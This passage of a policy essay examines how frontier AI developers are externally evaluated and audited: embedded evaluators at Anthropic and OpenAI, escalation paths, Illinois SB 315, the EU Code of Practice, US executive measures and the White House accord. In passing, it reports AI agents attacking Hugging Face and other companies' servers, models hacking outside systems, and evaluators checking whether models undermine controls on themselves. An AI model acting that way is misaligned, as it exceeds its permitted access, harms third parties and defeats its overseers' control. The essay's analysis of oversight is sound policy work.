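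Charnock and colleagues would let the developer make only narrow redactions to the report. They also discuss an exit clause that would let the developer block the findings but not hide that the assessment took place. This might attract nervous companies, but if a company used the clause, readers would not learn what the assessors found.

METR's published account of its work at Anthropic describes no formal procedure for escalating a serious finding to someone with more authority. Anthropic did act quickly on some findings, but the account doesn't indicate what METR could have done if Anthropic had refused. Charnock and colleagues propose three steps for escalation. Evaluators would first report to a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who would be accountable for the response. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, such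 as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If that also failed, the evaluators would tell a government agency.

Suppose evaluators find that nobody is monitoring a group of agents with access to a model's weights. The responsible officer agrees to fix this by the end of the month, then postpones the work because it would slow a training run. The evaluators would then go to the board. It is hard to decide when a delay is long enough, or a gap dangerous enough, to justify escalating, and Charnock and colleagues leave those thresholds for others to define. The last step also requires an agency with the power to act. A Boeing engineer acting for the FAA knows which agency to contact, but evaluators at an AI company may not.

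### What was in place by December 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea but did not commit to it.

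According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR's six-person team at Anthropic started work in October, and Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic said it was in early discussions with several organisations besides METR, SecureBio and Accenture, including Hugging Face, which has itself been attacked by a developer's agents.

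OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will put six people inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the evaluators will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right is valuable because it lets readers judge what the evaluators could not see.

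However, the access is "scoped", so Apollo's staff will see only what the agreement covers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He hoped the pilot would be a step towards it. He is right about the gap based on the published terms, which provide four months of scoped access rather than an open-ended place on the staff.

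### Delegates and embedded evaluators compared

| | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Outside evaluators inside an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Boeing | Another organisation, such as METR |
| Who selects them | Boeing, with FAA approval of each new member | The developer selects the organisation |
| Who pays | Boeing | METR's donors, in METR's case; Anthropic, in Accenture's |
| Basis for the work | Federal law and FAA rules | An agreement with the developer |
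| Power over the product | Can approve part of a design or refuse to | Can only report and recommend |
| Who can overrule the company | The FAA | Nobody, under the agreement alone |

The AI arrangement is clearly better on employment. Anthropic cannot cut a METR researcher's salary or put her near the top of a layoff list, the two kinds of retaliation that worried the panel on Boeing. METR also does not need the developers' money. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

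Evaluators embedded in AI companies have much less authority than aviation delegates. A Boeing delegate can refuse to approve a design, and the FAA can take the work back or withhold the type certificate. An embedded evaluator who finds something alarming can document it but can't make the developer act on it. The developer can also decline to renew the agreement.

Kalkar and colleagues fear that treating outside verifiers as assessors who work inside frontier companies makes capture more likely, in which evaluation comes to serve the developer more than the public. Friendliness adds to the danger, because evaluators who work alongside a company's staff for a year start to understand why a fix is taking so long and may stop asking about it.

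The argument for placing evaluators inside AI companies is that testing from outside misses too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Working inside may also keep the developer's secrets safer. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but an evaluator who uses the developer's laptops has less for attackers to steal.

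For now, the access deserves more weight than the risk of capture. The evaluators who worked on site found specific flaws, and Anthropic fixed at least one within a day. Nobody has yet shown that working on site made them more lenient, though this is weak evidence because there have been so few assessments. The 737 MAX case also applies less directly to embedded evaluators, because they approve nothing. Boeing's delegates worked for Boeing and had the FAA's authority to approve its designs, so their silence helped an unsafe aircraft get certified. A captured evaluator would mostly leave the public as badly informed as before.

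That would change if a regulator, an insurer or a customer treated the evaluators' presence as a form of approval. A lenient evaluator could then do real harm, and the developer would have a stronger reason to want a lenient one.

Some protections take few resources. Charnock et al. suggest rotating evaluators between assessments or, if there are too few people, having colleagues who do not work at the developer periodically review the findings. These reviewers could also check how many previously reported problems the developer has fixed, and whether the evaluators are still asking about the rest.

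## What laws and public commitments require of AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI invited the evaluators who work inside their companies. By December 2026, Illinois and the European Union had also included outside review in their rules for AI developers, and six American companies had promised the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month.

These measures call for both compliance audits and pre-release tests. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether a company followed its own published procedures, so a company can pass with a dangerous model or fail with a harmless one. In a pre-release test, an outsider tries out the model to learn what it can do. An audit can still be useful months after a launch, but a test is much less useful once millions of people have the model.

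| Measure | Outside review | Timing | Who sees the result | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance audit by a firm the developer hires | Yearly from 2028 | The public and the state, with redactions | No, but breaches can bring fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Tests by independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Before release | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | Yes, indirectly |
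| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | None required, only disclosure | At release | The public | No |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Government tests, if the developer volunteers | Up to 30 days before release | The government, in confidence | No |
| White House accord | Assessment of the company's controls | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | A committee of the company's board | Only if the company decides to stop |

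### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require frontier developers to retain an independent auditor every year. The details below come from the bill's engrossed text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). LegiScan's summary of the final bill (*IL SB0315*, 2026) lists the same main audit provisions.

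The audit requirement covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A company whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029, and its duty would begin around 1 April.

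Each of these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles catastrophic risks. The act limits these to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, its use of outside assessors and the security of its weights. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its duties to write, follow and publish this framework and to issue a report with each new model.

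The act's two main independence rules are that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would count, but it is debatable whether Accenture's business of selling services built on Claude would. The act sets no cooling-off period, doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, and doesn't expressly ban auditors from auditing their own advice. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor's report must list the people who did the work and disclose any conflicts of interest they have.

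The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", though few exist for auditing frontier AI. It must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists.

Auditors get access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company can make them read these on its premises and restrict their note-taking. This is better access to documents than most evaluators have had, but the act doesn't expressly let them run the model.

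Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but not material that is merely embarrassing, and it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The company makes the redactions itself, and it may redact even the copies it gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

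The audit measures a company against its own framework, so a company that promises more can get a worse result. Suppose one developer promises that outsiders will try long network intrusions before every launch, and skips them once. Another promises only "appropriate" internal testing and does a little. The auditor would have to report a material deviation at the first company and might find nothing wrong at the second, even if the second company's models were more dangerous. If the first company then weakened its promise, it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That would discourage companies from quietly weakening their frameworks, but a company writing its first one would still have a strong reason to keep it vague.

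The yearly audit schedule also fits the industry badly. Kalkar and colleagues estimated a pace of about one release every two months, at which a leading developer would release about six models between audits.

### Outside testing under the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with building weapons or loss of control over the model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they are doing so. Signing is voluntary, but the act also applies to companies that don't sign. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code that year. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluation, and Meta refused to sign.

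Appendix 3.5 of that chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. Unlike the Illinois audit, these tests examine the model itself, and signatories use the results to help decide whether to release it.

The code defines independence more broadly than SB 315. Evaluators may not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and the developer may not control their conclusions. A firm whose business relied on the developer's software could fail this test even if it owned no shares in the developer. The code sets no percentages, so it is unclear whether an evaluator that earns 30 per cent of its income from one developer is financially dependent on it. The code also requires evaluators to have expertise in the risk they are testing, experience of evaluating models and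 adequate information security.

Two other provisions would improve on current practice. The code suggests that 20 business days would be enough for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had to test Mythos 5.1. It also forbids developers to store and analyse evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission. This gives private test questions some protection where no secure enclave is available, but evaluators have to trust the company to comply.

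A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that has already been through the process, or if the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. To use the second exception, it must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. If it still appoints nobody, it may go ahead, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

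An exception like this was probably unavoidable when specialist evaluators employed only a few hundred people. But the developer writes the call for evaluators, sets the pay and access, and judges who is qualified. If it offered low pay and no more access than an ordinary user has, the best evaluators might not apply, and it could then claim the exception. The main safeguard is that the developer must explain in its model report to the EU's AI Office why it used no outside evaluator. The public may see only a summary of that report.

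The timetable is tight even for a company acting in good faith. A four-week call followed by four weeks of testing takes about two months, not counting time to agree contracts or fix the problems evaluators find. A developer that releases a model every two months would need standing agreements with several evaluators, which would save time but make those evaluators more dependent on the developer.

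The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2026. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million. Illinois can fine the same company at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

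### California and New York require only disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for much of the Illinois act. It requires a large developer to publish a framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When the developer releases a model, it must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could apparently comply by disclosing that. But if its framework promised outside testing and it did none, California could fine it up to $1 million for violating the framework.

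New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows nearly the same template as California's law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that the Illinois audit requirement has "no analog" in the California or New York law. Both states' bills had audit provisions that were dropped before enactment, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

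Unlike a poorly designed audit requirement, disclosure rules don't create a market for lenient auditors. If the law doesn't reward a company for having an outside report, the company has less reason to buy a worthless one. But a system card with one vague sentence about an unnamed evaluator might well satisfy disclosure rules.

### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June provides for voluntary testing before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers can give US national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a voluntary clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities (CGTN,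 2026).

*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House reviewed its AI testing framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early August. Companies may submit a model up to 30 days before its public release, and the government promises confidentiality. The capability threshold for submitting a model is classified.

Government testers don't depend on developers' fees, and they may know things about real cyberattacks that private evaluators don't. But because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't tell whether a company that didn't submit a model was avoiding scrutiny or had no reason to take part. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could hand over a model three days before launch and still be taking part.

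### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, were not among them. The accord has four layers, summarised in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

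1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent "external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

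This resembles the structure of a bank or a listed company, where staff run the controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm checks them again, and all three report to the audit committee. The accord follows financial auditing much more than drug trials or aviation. The outsider assesses controls that the company designed, and none of the four layers requires anyone outside the company to test a model before its release. A company could go further by hiring an outside evaluator to do this.

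Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility for safety, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text leaves open the possibility that the commitments will later become law.

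The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after a meeting with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up the in-house safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
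| Bring in minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim" to convene the independent board committee for a compliance review | 31 January 2027 |

The last commitment is weaker than the others because the companies say they "will aim" to hold the committee meeting by that date, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 30 December, even if no audit had taken place.

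The sequence is also awkward because the companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls. An auditor could use that month to learn how the company works, but if it helped write the standards, it would later be reviewing its own work.

The auditor's job has also changed slightly, from assessing whether controls work, as planned in September, to "monitor[ing] model safety" in the December statement. A firm that is good at checking access logs and approval records could assess controls but be unable to monitor model safety. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the task force, should recognise the difference because he used to run the SEC.

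### Who counts as an independent auditor?

Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' technology and security, made the most specific criticism of the accord in November. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. She also warned that an evaluator might agree to a narrow scope or have helped design the controls it was judging, and that customers could mistake its favourable report for approval of the whole system.

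Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent quality checks, with accreditation where appropriate. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so these rules would bring it business and could exclude some of its competitors. This conflict is a reason for caution about her proposals, particularly accreditation. She is still correct about the gap, because the accord's third layer uses the word "independent" without defining it.

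In practice, each company will choose its own definition of independence. Anthropic could count METR, which takes no money from it, or Accenture, which sells Claude-based products, and either would satisfy the accord's wording. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could quickly adopt AEF-1 or the EU's definition. They would then be writing the rules for their own auditors, but outsiders could at least check who meets a published definition.

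### Proposals in Congress

Two federal proposals could change what the law requires. The FRONTIER AI Act deals with compulsory audits, and the Great American AI Act has circulated as a draft. Neither was law at the start of December 2026, and their prospects looked poor. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump was still opposing federal legislation in September and that Congress was at an impasse. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, described consensus as "elusive".

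Under SB 315, Illinois can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own rules if it requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's own. Developers that follow the substitute comply with the Illinois act, but a developer violates the act if it declares that it will follow the substitute and then doesn't. Illinois could therefore end up enforcing federal guidance. The White House accord almost certainly wouldn't qualify as a substitute, since it doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit or report incidents.

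A federal law could also prevent the Illinois audits from ever beginning if it overrode state AI laws and set a weaker audit requirement, or none at all. Congress has already tried to override these laws.

### One bad result under each set of rules

The hypothetical evaluator with 30 hacking puzzles shows how differently these measures would work. Suppose it counts the six near misses as successes and reports a score of 67 per cent. The developer has published a policy of adding safeguards before launch if the score reaches 60 per cent, but it launches without them.

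Under the EU code, the company would have to decide whether the risk was acceptable, knowing this result, and then defend its decision to the AI Office. The Commission could eventually order the model off the European market, and the company would know on Tuesday that this might happen.

If a company broke its own framework in Illinois, nobody would intervene at the time. The next auditor should find the breach, perhaps ten months later. The attorney general could then seek a fine of up to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the act covers. Publication might hurt the company more than the fine. California could impose a similar penalty, but it does not require a yearly audit, so it would be less likely to learn of the breach.

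If the company had submitted the model under the June order, government testers might have found the same weakness. They could then have warned the company and started protecting government networks. Under the accord, the evaluator's finding should reach the board committee, which could choose to stop the launch if the report arrived by Monday.

If the graders had instead chosen the stricter definition of success and reported 47 per cent, none of these rules would have triggered a warning. The EU's definition of independence gives some protection against this because it covers control over an evaluator's conclusions, but none of the measures requires graders to work without knowing the threshold.

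### The case for voluntary schemes

Voluntary commitments can take effect faster than laws. The accord's signatories gave themselves three months to hire an auditor, while Illinois allowed about 18 months between the signing of SB 315 and the first audit requirement. Companies can also revise a voluntary scheme as they learn. A legislature writing detailed testing rules in 2024 would probably have focused on chatbots answering questions, and might have missed agents that attack other companies' servers during an evaluation.

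Sacks argues more broadly that unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to American innovation and that the country has to clear bureaucratic obstacles to win the AI race. How much this applies to audits depends on how much they burden companies. Illinois lets companies launch a model without waiting for an auditor, so its audits should require money and staff time but cause little delay. Compulsory testing before release would slow companies down more, especially if there were too few evaluators.

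Trump gave a different reason for self-policing, saying that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to "get into." METR's three weeks inside Anthropic suggest that this difficulty comes mostly from how much access outsiders get.

The shortage of evaluators is a better argument for going slowly. If the law forced every large developer to hire an auditor at once, many would get a bad one. MultiState sees Illinois's 2028 start date as time to build up the profession. The problem is more acute under the accord, because six of the world's richest companies are looking for auditors in the same few weeks.

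### The case for compulsory ones

A company with something to hide can stay out of a voluntary scheme or leave it. Even a careful company may hesitate to spend a month on outside testing if its rivals won't. A rule that binds all developers removes that disadvantage, which may be why some have supported regulation. According to MultiState, OpenAI endorsed the framework shared by the three state laws as the basis for a national standard.

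Most of the harm from a disaster would also fall on people other than the developers. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks, since the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions (quoted in Duball's article). This is the usual economic argument for regulating pollution, and it doesn't depend on anyone at the companies being dishonest.

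Promises made to a president can also be short-lived. Joe Biden's 2023 order required developers to share safety test results with the government, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The next president could lose interest in the accord just as quickly.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the story is right, OpenAI already had people doing something like the work of the accord's second layer, and their managers overruled them. An outside auditor and a board committee would make that harder. But the committee's members are directors of the company, the managers may choose the auditor, and nobody outside the company has a right to see the auditor's report.

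Audits can be dishonest even when they are mandatory. A court order required the factories in Gujarat to submit audits, and many of the reports were false. The factories chose and paid their own auditors, as developers in Illinois will. Gujarat didn't let a factory keep the same auditor for more than three years, and Illinois has no such limit.
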